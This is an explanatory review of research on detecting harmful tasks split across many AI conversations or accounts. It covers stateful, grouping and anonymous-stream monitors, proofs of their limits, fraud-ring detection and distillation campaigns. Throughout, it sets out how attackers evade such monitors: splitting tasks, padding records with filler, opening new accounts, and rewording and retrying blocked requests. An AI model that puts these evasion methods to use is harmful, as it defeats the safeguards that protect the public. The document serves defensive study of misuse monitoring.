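Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel. It refuses if a reader asks directly. But one account could ask who left the house before midnight, another who owned the walking stick, and a third who inherits the money. An honest reader might ask any of these questions, yet together the answers may identify the murderer.

A monitor that judges each conversation alone gets only a weak clue from each question. Suppose one reader in 100,000 wants to spoil the ending, and such questions are three times as common among spoilers as among honest readers. After one question, the chance that the reader is a spoiler is 3 in 100,000. If the same reader asks ten such questions and the clues are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which brings the chance to 37%. If the ten questions come from ten accounts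 instead, the monitor treats them as ten readers, each with a 3 in 100,000 chance of being a spoiler.

A card issuer does the same sum when it combines clues about a payment. The clues aren't fully independent here either, since an honest fan of the novel may also ask ten questions about it.

Splitting a task also helps attackers in practice. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tried two harmful tasks on nine models over 1,080 runs. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task arrived in one request, 26% when the parts arrived one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new conversation. Splitting made little difference for two of the models.

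Brown and colleagues spread difficult computer security exercises over many accounts. An ordinary monitor, which judged one conversation at a time, caught these attacks about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The attackers could also take more than twice as many steps before the monitor caught them. An attack within one conversation typically got as far as gaining access to a system, while a distributed attack could complete nearly the whole break-in.

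### Remembering the conversation

A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones. The simplest kind rereads the whole conversation whenever a new message arrives. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed such a monitor in 2025. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi rebuilt it in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) and tested it on 582 harmful split tasks and 583 harmless ones. Its recall, or detection rate, was 96%, compared with 78% for a monitor that read only the current message.

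Both figures are for a monitor that is allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless tasks, which is far too many for a real service. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm came after the model first did something harmful and before it finished the task. The conversation monitor's first alarm fell within that window in only 17% of the harmful tasks, and the best monitor they tried reached 50%. Almost all the badly timed alarms were too early. Most of the conversation monitor's early alarms came just one message too soon, which would hardly matter in practice, but some monitors raised theirs at preparatory steps that did no harm.

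Like a shop that counts only its own declined payments, this monitor starts again from nothing with each new conversation.

### Keeping a record of each user

A monitor can combine evidence across a user's requests, much as a bank can add up a customer's cash deposits over several days. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) scored every request a user made across all conversations and kept the 30 most suspicious. A language model then judged from those 30 whether the user was splitting up a harmful task.

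The test was strict because the harmful and harmless requests looked alike. The harmful ones were parts of biology and security questions that leading models refuse to answer, and the harmless ones were parts of similar questions that they answer. The researchers measured how often a detector ranked a harmful item above a harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A safety filter that judged single requests scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

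Keeping a record of each user helped a large model that read the records more than a small one the researchers had trained for the job. The score for telling harmful users from harmless ones rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small one.

Brown and colleagues kept a record of the most suspicious requests because an attacker can defeat a record of the latest ones by sending harmless requests until the harmful ones drop off. But this padding still caused many more false alarms even with their record. If one harmless request in a hundred looks suspicious, an honest user who has sent 400 requests has about four suspicious ones on record, so the four real steps of a split task hardly stand out. They concluded that split tasks could still often get past such a monitor.

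A simpler idea is to give a language model everything the user has sent. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, found that a model reading the full log caught about half as many attacks when each conversation revealed less about the attack. The logs were well within the length the model could read, so the problem was finding the few important lines. When the same model instead read a memory of the 50 most suspicious fragments, its detection rate fell much less. The test was small, with 54 scenarios of each kind and one family of models.

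An attacker can fill a monitor's short memory with copies of one message. When Isak and Dressman repeated one part of an attack 25 times, the recall of a monitor that kept 20 messages fell from 59% to 43%. The recall of their own monitor, Magnet, fell only from 73% to 66%, because it keeps a checklist instead of messages. Experts first list the components that a certain kind of attack needs. After each conversation, a language model reads the answers the user received and checks off any components they contain. Magnet flags the user once they have collected a set share of any list. Repeating a component adds nothing to the record, and a false cover story doesn't help the attacker, because Magnet looks only at the model's answers.

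In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75% of attacks, against 45% for a monitor that judged each conversation separately. About 95% of its flags were correct, but about half the scenarios were harmful. That works out to three or four of every hundred harmless users being flagged, which would be tens of thousands of people on a service with a million users. Magnet also resembles a signature detector in that it can find only the kinds of attack that experts have already broken down into parts.

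Each of these records covers a single user, so an attacker can evade them by opening more accounts, much as money launderers split deposits among several banks. Isak and Dressman assumed the attacker would not do this, but they suggest that future monitors could link accounts by payment method or device, which are harder to change than a user name.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 compares requests from all accounts while the service is running. It handles each new request as follows:

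1. A language model scores the request, together with the conversation so far, from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it is.
2. Another model turns the text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, as BinaryShield does.
3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of each existing group of earlier conversations, whichever accounts they came from. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
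4. Each group keeps its most suspicious members, without duplicates, and the monitor adds up the highest scores.
5. If the total is high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious members side by side and then allows or refuses the new request. It also does this if the request looks very suspicious by itself, but not suspicious enough to refuse outright.

Suppose the bookshop's monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and sends a group of requests to the language model when its five highest scores add up to at least 1.5. Five accounts each ask one question about the detective novel, and the questions score 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. No score is close to the refusal threshold, but they add up to 1.7, so the language model reads the questions together and may detect that they all help to identify the murderer. Brown and colleagues instructed their model to treat evidence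 from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one.

The monitor compares each request with groups of earlier conversations because comparing it with every conversation would take too long. A million conversations might form only a few thousand groups. The language model in the last step is slow, but it reads so few requests that about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitors on 50 computer security tasks, which they counted as forbidden. They hid the attack conversations among 10 or 100 times as many innocent ones from programming agents and web chats. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The ordinary monitor in the table used the same language model but judged each conversation alone.

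| Innocent conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive settings | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, more sensitive settings | Grouping | 85.0% | 4.30% |

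The grouping monitor caught more campaigns than an ordinary monitor at the same false positive rate, or as many with about half the false alarms. It also caught them about 30% earlier. In the larger stream, its delay was 25.4 harmful steps, against 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68% of campaigns. This measure counts a missed campaign as running to its end, so part of the gain comes from missing fewer campaigns.

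Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as innocent traffic becomes very large. To catch about 85% of campaigns, the monitor also had to refuse something in more of the innocent conversations, about 3% in the smaller stream and 4.3% in the larger one. This is probably because more innocent conversations join each group, and their occasional high scores raise its total.

Misuse is much rarer on real services than in either stream. If only ten accounts in a million belonged to campaigns, as in the earlier example, a false positive rate of 1.47% would again make almost every flag wrong. The test's policy was deliberately strict and could block legitimate security work, so a real service might have fewer false alarms. Checking in stages should also reduce them, but the same language model did both the scoring and the group reading, so the two stages probably make some of the same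 mistakes.

The monitor did well against testers who could see its scores and groups. It flagged all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation, and 82% of the 644 in which they tried to mislead the model that reads the groups. During the tests, ambiguous requests stayed in a group's record too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and ranks what remains. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works hard to disguise each part can still hide evidence and complete some of the task.

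The closest counterpart in card fraud is the search for the shop where criminals copied a set of cards. A card network can link the cards more reliably, because it has a record of which ones were used there. The monitor links conversations by subject, and thousands of honest people may share an interest in computer security.

### Doing without account data

Brown and colleagues' monitor still uses sessions to tell whether evidence comes from several places. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider has no reliable information about who sent each request, so requests arrive as one long stream of anonymous text.

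Grouping requests by subject does not work well in such a stream, because the parts of a split task can be about different subjects. The walking stick and the will have little in common except the murder. Sun and colleagues therefore trained an encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers, to group requests by purpose. They had three language models split 8,681 harmful goals into parts. The training moved the parts of each goal towards each other and towards the full goal, which helped to connect otherwise unrelated parts. It also moved harmless requests away from all of them.

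The same three models also split about 250,000 harmless tasks. Without these examples, the encoder might have learned to recognise only the style of a split request, and then flagged honest people who divide up their work.

For each new request, TwinGate makes up to two comparisons with the earlier requests it has stored:

1. An ordinary encoder, without the special training, looks for an earlier request that means almost the same thing. If it finds one, TwinGate repeats the decision it made then. This stops a popular harmless question from looking like a campaign just because many people ask it.
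2. If there is no such request, the specially trained encoder looks for an earlier request with a similar purpose. TwinGate blocks the new request if it finds a close match and otherwise allows it.

The first part of a new attack will normally get through, because TwinGate has nothing to match it with. On average, TwinGate intervened at part 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Waiting for two matches instead of one would delay the average intervention to part 3.40 and reduce recall from 77% to 73%.

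The main test used harmful goals that the encoder had not seen in training. TwinGate caught more than 76% of the split tasks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. As in Brown and colleagues' test, catching a task meant blocking at least one of its parts. A monitor that read a fixed number of recent requests caught a similar share of tasks but blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. The test probably put this monitor at a disadvantage, because neighbouring requests in an anonymous stream mostly come from different people.

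TwinGate's false positive rate looks much lower than the grouping monitor's because it counts requests instead of conversations. An innocent conversation of seven requests would have about a 1.4% chance of at least one wrong block, close to the 1.47% in Brown and colleagues' larger stream. The tests used different attacks and innocent traffic, so they can't show which monitor is better. TwinGate's rate might be higher on a busy service, where each request could match more stored requests by accident.

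Sun and colleagues also let an automated attacker adapt to TwinGate. The attacker succeeded about 99% of the time with no defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Rewording every part raised this to 16%, and giving the attacker a complete copy of the trained encoder raised it to only 18%. Repeated attempts helped little because TwinGate also stored the failed ones, which made later parts easier to recognise. Similarly, Brown and colleagues' monitor detected its testers because they repeated their jailbreaks.

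An attacker who spreads requests out over a long time may be harder to catch. TwinGate can process more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, and one of them can hold about six million earlier requests, so the memory would fill up in about an hour. Sun and colleagues merged similar old requests to save space, then tested attacks whose parts arrived as far apart as possible. TwinGate lost little accuracy when its memory was a quarter of the size of the traffic, but much more when it was only a tenth. A provider can buy more memory, but keeping users' requests for months also reduces their privacy.

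A card issuer that worked like TwinGate would score payments without knowing whose card was used. If two payments each bought an item on a thief's typical shopping list, it couldn't tell whether they came from one thief or two honest customers. TwinGate has the same difficulty with harmless questions that could also help with a harmful task. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that the way requests group together sets the limit on what such monitors can achieve. No defence they tested, including a version of TwinGate, both stopped the attacks and kept false alarms low.

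## What can no monitor know from the requests alone?

Suppose three accounts each ask the bookshop's chatbot one of the three questions about the detective novel. In one case, all three accounts belong to one reader who wants to spoil the ending, and in another, they belong to three strangers who are each puzzled by a different chapter. If the wording, accounts and times are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies only on these will make the same decisions in both.

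Sun and colleagues built their proof on a pair of worlds like this. A provider can see who asked for what, but not who later combines the answers. Their ideal monitor stores every request, has unlimited computing power and has exact information about what each request could help to achieve, but it still can't tell the two worlds apart. Studying the model's draft answers or internal calculations doesn't help either, because the model computes both from the same requests.

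The idea that people can assemble something forbidden from permitted answers is older. *LLM Censorship* (2023) called this "mosaic prompting" and argued that developers should treat it as a security problem, which better classifiers would not solve. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, then measured it. They had a small model break up questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that safety filters would block. It put the parts to a larger, filtered model and combined the answers. They scored how much it learned with

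leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the small model gave to the correct answer before and after the attack. A rise from 10% to 90% scores a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold. Splitting questions leaked more than a well-known automated jailbreak method did.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved that if a provider limits how much each answer can leak, the guarantee for a hundred answers is at least a hundred times weaker than for one. They showed that the same limit restricts what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with forbidden subjects. Their proof does not show how many honest requests a provider would have to refuse, but Sun and colleagues worked that out.

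### The price of stopping every attack

A matched benign request asks for the same thing as one part of a split task, but the person asking has no harmful purpose and does not combine the answer with the other parts. An honest reader's question about the walking stick is an example. These requests are the hardest for a monitor because recognising what they ask for gives no reason to block them.

Suppose that, besides the spoiler, twenty honest readers ask who left the house, ten ask about the walking stick and four ask about the inheritance. The chatbot can protect the ending by withholding any one answer, and withholding the one about the inheritance affects the fewest people. But it can't tell which of the five people asking is the spoiler, so it has to refuse all five. If it refused them only half the time, it would stop the spoiler half the time and refuse two honest readers on average.

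The same reasoning works for many tasks at once. Let B be the average number of innocent requests that the provider blocks, and let D be the number it must block to stop every task. D is the sum, over all tasks, of the matched benign requests for each task's least requested part. Then

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B / D)

In the bookshop, D is 4, so blocking two innocent requests leaves the spoiler with a 50% chance. The formula assumes that the attacker tries each part only once, that no part belongs to two tasks, and that the monitor has no evidence about which of the matching requests is the attacker's.

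Sun and colleagues' simplest case has 91 tasks with 365 parts in total, and one matched benign request for each part. Blocking one part of every task stops all the attacks but also blocks 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 24.9%. If the provider is willing to block only 1% of benign requests, at least 96% of attacks would succeed.

The provider must also coordinate its decisions across tasks to do as well as the formula allows. Suppose it can stop each of ten tasks only half the time. If it decides separately for each task, an attacker who needs only one of them will succeed 99.9% of the time. If it tosses one coin to decide whether to stop all ten or none, the attacker will succeed 50% of the time.

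In the researchers' main data, each part had between 10 and 53 matched benign requests, 11,393 in total. Stopping every task meant blocking 1,998 of those benign requests, or 17.5%. If every kind of request became 32 times as common, the percentage would stay the same, but the provider would refuse 32 times as many people. The percentage falls somewhat when tasks share parts, because one block can then stop several tasks. It was 13.4% when the researchers made tasks share 80% of their parts.

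### Why returning customers help

The 17.5% applies when every honest request comes from a customer who is new to the provider. If all the honest questions about the inheritance come from one book club instead, the chatbot refuses the club's first question, because the club is new, but then recognises the club and answers the rest. It still refuses a spoiler with a new account.

In Sun and colleagues' data, this rule would block one innocent request per task, or 91 of the 11,393 matched benign requests. Full protection would therefore mean blocking 0.8% of them instead of 17.5%, although the requests themselves are identical. A card issuer benefits in the same way from knowing a cardholder's past purchases.

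Real customers probably fall between these extremes. The researchers randomly assigned the honest requests to customer groups in 800 ways and applied a rule that blocks newcomers, allowing it to block at most 1% of matched benign requests. Median attack success was 80%, and success fell below 36% in only about one arrangement in twenty. Using more of each customer's history worked better than this rule when groups returned often.

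### What retries do

An attacker whose request is blocked can reword it and try again under another identity. Card testers likewise learn from an issuer's answers which card numbers work.

Let R be the number of attempts allowed for each part, and let β be the share of matched benign requests that the provider blocks, counting retries by honest customers. Let d be the share of honest customers it must refuse to stop every task. The limit becomes

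lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β)))

With one attempt, this is the earlier formula written in percentages. In the favourable case, d is 0.8%, so a provider that accepts blocking 1% can stop every attack. At least 37% of attacks succeed with two attempts, and 92% with sixteen. Repeated attempts help attackers because the provider has to refuse a persistent attacker every time, and the honest newcomers it refuses also try again, so the same allowance of blocks protects fewer tasks.

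The effect of retries depends partly on how the provider counts its mistakes. If it counts honest customers who never get an answer, instead of refused requests, the number of retries makes no difference to the formula. But the provider must then recognise the same part of a task every time, however the attacker words it, and real monitors can't do that. Suppose a task has four parts and each attempt at a part has a 50% chance of getting through. The attacker gets all four parts 6% of the time with one attempt at each, and 88% of the time with five attempts at each.

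Attackers can also learn which kinds of request get through. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker that saw only whether each request was answered or blocked. Its median success rate across 3,072 settings was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never changed approach. The provider learns much less from the same decisions, because a block does not show whether the request came from an attacker or an honest customer.

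### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To test real monitors, the researchers wrote small computer security tasks and ran them only in an isolated environment. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it outright and a weaker local model could not do it alone. The local model also had to split the task into parts that the protected service would answer and that worked when combined. Other models then rewrote each part as requests with innocent purposes. A rewritten request counted as matched only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the original.

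Each part had an original request and matched ones. The researchers rotated which of these counted as the attacker's, so that a monitor could not succeed by recognising a writing style. They also mixed in ordinary requests from public collections. A policy could block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones.

The ten policies consisted of one with no defence, eight monitors, and one privileged policy that was told exactly which part each request asked for. The table shows results for six of them when the attacker had one attempt at each part.

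| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Score based on the words in each request | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Privileged policy, one record for all customers | 0% | 22.3% |

The running summary was the best of the monitors that stayed within both limits, but it stopped only about one attack in forty. The privileged policy stopped every attack but blocked far too many honest requests, because unrelated people together often asked for all the parts of a task and because it had to decide on each request before later ones arrived. With hindsight, blocking about 17% would have been enough. When the policy kept a separate record for each customer instead, it blocked no honest requests but stopped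 no attacks, because every attack request came from a new customer.

The researchers then tested the monitors on 11 families of tasks not used in training. When matched benign requests were plentiful, every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second. When there was only one matched benign request for each attack request, the running summary held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but that rose to 84% by the fifth.

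In a separate test, with thresholds that mostly kept the monitors within the limits, only 9% of attacks succeeded against the score based on words, and none succeeded against a monitor that compared requests with a list of known parts. After a single retry, about 99% of attacks succeeded against both.

On the unfamiliar tasks, the researchers also tried 1,381 monitor settings and compared how often each blocked attack requests with how often it blocked matched benign ones. The median ratio was 1.03, so a typical setting blocked attack requests hardly more often than benign ones. Given the proof, we would expect this of monitors that recognise the subject of a request but can't see where the answer goes.

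The results for individual monitors are weaker evidence than the proof. All the matched benign requests began with the same 162-character passage, which the original attack requests lacked. A word-based score separated the two kinds almost perfectly, but did no better than chance once the researchers deleted the passage. Rotating the attacker's role kept this flaw from helping the monitors, but the passage also interfered with four of them, which used a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of a request. That excerpt usually ended before the actual question.

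The test also handicapped TwinGate, which read less than 5% of a typical request. After the researchers fixed this, it could partly distinguish requests for parts of the tasks from ordinary ones, but it still blocked nothing at any setting within both limits. TwinGate had done far better in the earlier test by Sun and colleagues, but the harmless requests in that test came from general collections of instructions and were not chosen to ask for the same things as the attacks.

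### How far the limit applies

The limit applies only when honest people also want every part of a task. If one part has no innocent use, the provider can block it without affecting honest customers. The proof therefore matters most in fields such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Ordinary classifiers may be enough for a weapon that requires a step only a weapon-maker would need, if they reliably recognise that step.

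The tasks were also synthetic, small and all about programming, and the results come from one company's models in July 2026. Of the original 491 tasks, only 262 could be split and reassembled successfully even with no defence. An attack counted as successful once the attacker had received an answer to every part, so someone with a new task would succeed less often than the figures suggest.

Wrongly blocked requests also look much rarer as a share of all innocent traffic. In one of the tests, matched benign requests made up only 0.061% of innocent traffic, and the privileged policy would have stopped every attack by blocking about 0.016% of innocent requests. Sun and colleagues preferred not to judge monitors this way, because adding unrelated traffic lowers the share any monitor blocks while the same people are still refused. That seems right for everyday tasks, but a provider might accept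 those refusals to prevent a catastrophe. The share blocked would also be larger in a real service, which would have to protect far more than the 23 tasks in that test.

The refusals affect particular professions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's security partners found that its models refused questions that could serve either attack or defence.

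Another assumption is that attackers can always appear as new customers, which is realistic where accounts are cheap. Min (2025) reports that criminals can buy verification for a fake social media account for as little as 8 cents, according to a University of Cambridge index that tracks prices on more than 500 platforms. The experiment's tasks had at most six parts, so a separate account for each part would cost at most 48 cents at that price. An AI provider could make each account more expensive by requiring a payment card or an identity document.

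Real attackers may also be less careful than the proof assumes. Brown and colleagues' testers gave themselves away through repetition, but the formula applies to an attacker who leaves no such traces. A provider can therefore hope to hold most campaigns below the success rate the formula gives, but should not count on doing so against the most capable ones.

Finally, the proof covers a provider that sees requests but not what happens afterwards. A provider often sees more when its model works as an agent. Pramod and colleagues describe an agent that drafts a deceptive email, sends it, collects the passwords that come back and emails the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor that watches these actions can see the harm directly, without working out who combined which answers.

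In one study, monitors that judged an agent's actions scored 0.95 on split tasks, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.99 on attacks that hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, while monitors that judged the conversation's content scored only 0.52 on the same attacks. But each test kept the whole task in one record, so the results do not show how well these monitors work when a task is spread across many accounts. An attacker can also ask only for pieces of code and run them elsewhere, and then the provider sees no harmful action.

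### What would escape the limit

A provider can get around the limit by getting information that the requests don't contain, or by controlling what people can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues mention reliable links between accounts, payments, reputation and trustworthy reports of what happened afterwards. A provider could also restrict the tools an agent may use, or run the agent's code only in a closed environment. Most of these measures make the service less private or harder for honest people to use.

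OpenAI already limits some abilities to people it has checked. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, vetted security workers get fewer refusals from its classifiers, but OpenAI still restricts requests that could cause real harm. According to Axios, users with the highest level of approval can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on work such as looking for software flaws.

In the formula, vetting makes honest professionals equivalent to recognisable returning customers. If most matched benign requests came from vetted people, the provider could refuse the same requests from strangers with a loss closer to 0.8% than to 17.5%. Retries would also do less damage, because the provider could keep refusing strangers without turning away the professionals. The honest people refused would then mainly be those without approval, such as students and hobbyists, and attackers would have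 a reason to steal or rent vetted accounts.

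## Can accounts run by one operator be recognised by their behaviour?

If an AI provider could reliably link accounts run by the same operator, it could get around the limit that Sun and colleagues proved for split tasks. But a careful operator will not pay for every account with the same card. Social networks have the same difficulty with fake accounts, and some now study what groups of accounts do together, because making one account look ordinary is easier than making a thousand look unrelated.

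### Accounts that act in step

Facebook users can "Like" the Page of a business or other organisation to follow it. A Page with many Likes looks popular, so some owners buy Likes from operators who control many accounts. Facebook can't tell from a single Like whether it is genuine. But its other defences made it hard to fake or steal accounts in large numbers, so operators had to use the same accounts for many customers.

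*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) uses this weakness to detect groups of at least n users who all Liked the same m Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a short time window. Suppose n is 20, m is 5 and the window is two hours. The detector would flag twenty accounts that all Liked a bakery's Page within two hours on Monday morning, a gym's within two hours on Tuesday night, and three more Pages in the same way later on. Liking five Pages is not unusual for one account, but twenty real fans of those Pages would hardly ever Like each one within the same two hours.

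In effect, this limits how fast a group of accounts can act together. The twenty accounts can Like four Pages together without setting off the detector. To Like a fifth customer's Page, the operator must use new accounts or spread the Likes over a longer time.

Checking every possible group of users and Pages would take far too long, so CopyCatch starts with a guessed set of Pages and a time for each. It finds the users who Liked most of those Pages around those times. It then shifts each time to take in more of these users, and swaps one Page for another if the swap keeps every Like already in the group and adds more. It repeats these steps until nothing changes. Facebook ran many such searches at once over billions of Likes. An account that skips one of the Pages can still end up in the group, because a user has to match only most of them.

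A system published in 2014 extended the idea to other actions, such as logging in, installing apps and uploading photos. Accounts can repeat these actions but can Like a Page only once, so the system looked for groups of accounts that were loosely in step over time. However, some sellers of fake Likes stayed out of step. They delivered Likes slowly and also Liked popular Pages, as ordinary users do. Facebook's detection did not work well against them.

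### Groups with too many links

A seller of fake reviews can deliver them slowly but still has to deliver them, and each one links a fake account to a paying customer. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, ignored timing and looked for groups with unusually many such links. For any group S of accounts and the things they review or follow, they calculated the score

g(S) = f(S) / |S|

where |S| is the number of members, counting both accounts and things, and f(S) is the total weight of the links between them. If the defender already suspects some members for other reasons, f(S) can include that too.

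As an example, let every link weigh 1. Ten fake accounts each review the same ten restaurants, which makes 100 links among 20 members and a score of 5. Elsewhere, 1,000 honest people each review two of 200 other restaurants. They have 2,000 links among 1,200 members, so their score is only about 1.7. FRAUDAR finds the fake group as follows:

1. It starts with every account and every restaurant.
2. It removes the member whose links to the rest weigh the least.
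3. It calculates the score of the members that remain, and repeats the removal until none are left.
4. It returns whichever group had the highest score along the way.

In this example, the honest reviewers are removed first because each has only two links. The restaurants they reviewed then lose those links and are removed too, which leaves the fake group.

This shortcut may miss the highest-scoring group, but the group it returns always scores at least half as much. Each member of the best group must have links within it that together weigh at least as much as the group's score, or removing that member would raise the score. FRAUDAR always removes whatever has the lightest links, so just before it first removes a member of that group, everything still present has links that weigh at least as much as the best score. Adding up those weights counts each link twice, once at each end, so the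 score at that point is at least half the best one.

The ten fake accounts could also review fifty popular restaurants each to look normal. This camouflage doesn't help, because the original group still has 100 links among 20 members and a score of 5. In practice Hooi and colleagues gave less weight to links with popular things, since many honest accounts share those. A link to something with d reviews or followers weighs

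1 / log(d + 5)

With natural logarithms, a review of a café that has five reviews weighs 0.43, and a follow of a star with a million followers weighs 0.07. The weight depends only on the café or star, so a fake account cannot reduce it by writing more reviews elsewhere, as it could if the weight fell with the number of reviews the account had written.

The guarantee also limits how much fraud can go undetected. On a set of TripAdvisor reviews, fifty fake accounts working for between 100 and 1,000 places could avoid detection only if they made fewer than 2% of the possible links between those accounts and places, or under one fake review per place. The calculation assumes that at least half of each place's reviews are fake. The limit also depends on honest users, because a fake group that is much less dense than the densest honest group will probably avoid detection.

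Hooi and colleagues ran FRAUDAR on a 2009 record of Twitter with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It found a group of 4,031 accounts that followed 4,313 others, with 68% of all possible follows present. The researchers checked samples by hand, without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had picked. They judged 57% of the sampled followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of accounts of similar popularity outside the group. Many had posted advertisements for services that sell followers, and Twitter had not acted against them for seven years.

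*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Mathur, Liu and colleagues) describes a more recent Google system for video platforms that also starts with groups. It clusters accounts by technical signals and activity patterns, then checks whether the accounts in a cluster post similar machine-made videos. Judging a cluster takes less computing per decision than scanning every video. It also protects lone artists who use AI tools, since the system mainly targets groups. In tests of the part that judges content, 95% of its automatic decisions against two kinds of video were correct, and it found 83% of the bad videos of one kind and 68% of the other. Google keeps its clustering signals secret, so outsiders can't test that part.

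### What gave the distillers away

Accounts that one operator runs on a model service can share payment methods, internet addresses, working hours and subjects. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three illicit distillation campaigns that the company attributes to the Chinese AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns obtained over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

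Different signs exposed each campaign. DeepSeek's accounts made over 150,000 exchanges, with identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types for over 3.4 million exchanges, and the variety made them harder to recognise as one operation. But the metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Metadata and signs of shared infrastructure linked over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, and their timing matched its published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services.

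The content of requests also helped link accounts to one operator. A single request for a model to act as a careful data analyst is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw variations of prompts like this arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some operators made this pattern harder to detect. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

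Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports larger campaigns. The companies are those to which Anthropic attributes the traffic.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
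| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 per account. It also added one fixed prompt to every request, which even a signature detector could match. Moonshot's ten-day operation was far less conspicuous because it sent Claude almost 300,000 requests that its own customers had written, about six a day per account.

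When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking accounts can therefore reveal the reseller that runs them without showing whose requests they carry. So Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and then act against the whole campaign, instead of banning accounts one at a time.

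These reports cover only the campaigns that Anthropic found, and they don't give the number of innocent accounts that showed similar signs. The strongest evidence, such as payments, metadata and reports from partners, came from outside the text of the requests. An operator who hides that information leaves the provider with much less evidence.

### When only the requests are left

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asked what a provider could still learn in that situation. Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised IP address as an account. Khilar then added a simulated campaign of 50 accounts to weekly groups of these accounts. The campaign sent about 1,640 requests a week. Each of its accounts sent about 33, as many as a typical user, so request volume did not distinguish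 them from ordinary accounts.

The monitor works in four steps:

1. It turns each account's requests into a list of numbers that summarises their subjects.
2. It compares this summary with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks, to see how the account departs from normal.
3. It looks for a group of accounts that depart from normal in a similar way.
4. It scores how strongly the group concentrates on one subject, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than almost any group reached in past weeks.

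Khilar developed the monitor on 24 weeks of conversations, then fixed every setting and ran it once on 17 later weeks. The table shows how often three versions raised an alarm in those later weeks. The version in the second column gives more weight to accounts that depart further from normal. The next uses only the direction of the departure, meaning which subjects an account favours. The last also uses direction, but scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

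| Traffic added to the group | By size | By direction | By direction, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign that sends questions from a public maths dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with ordinary requests making up half | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign of real users' requests, chosen to include more maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Innocent customer who tests a model from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
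| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

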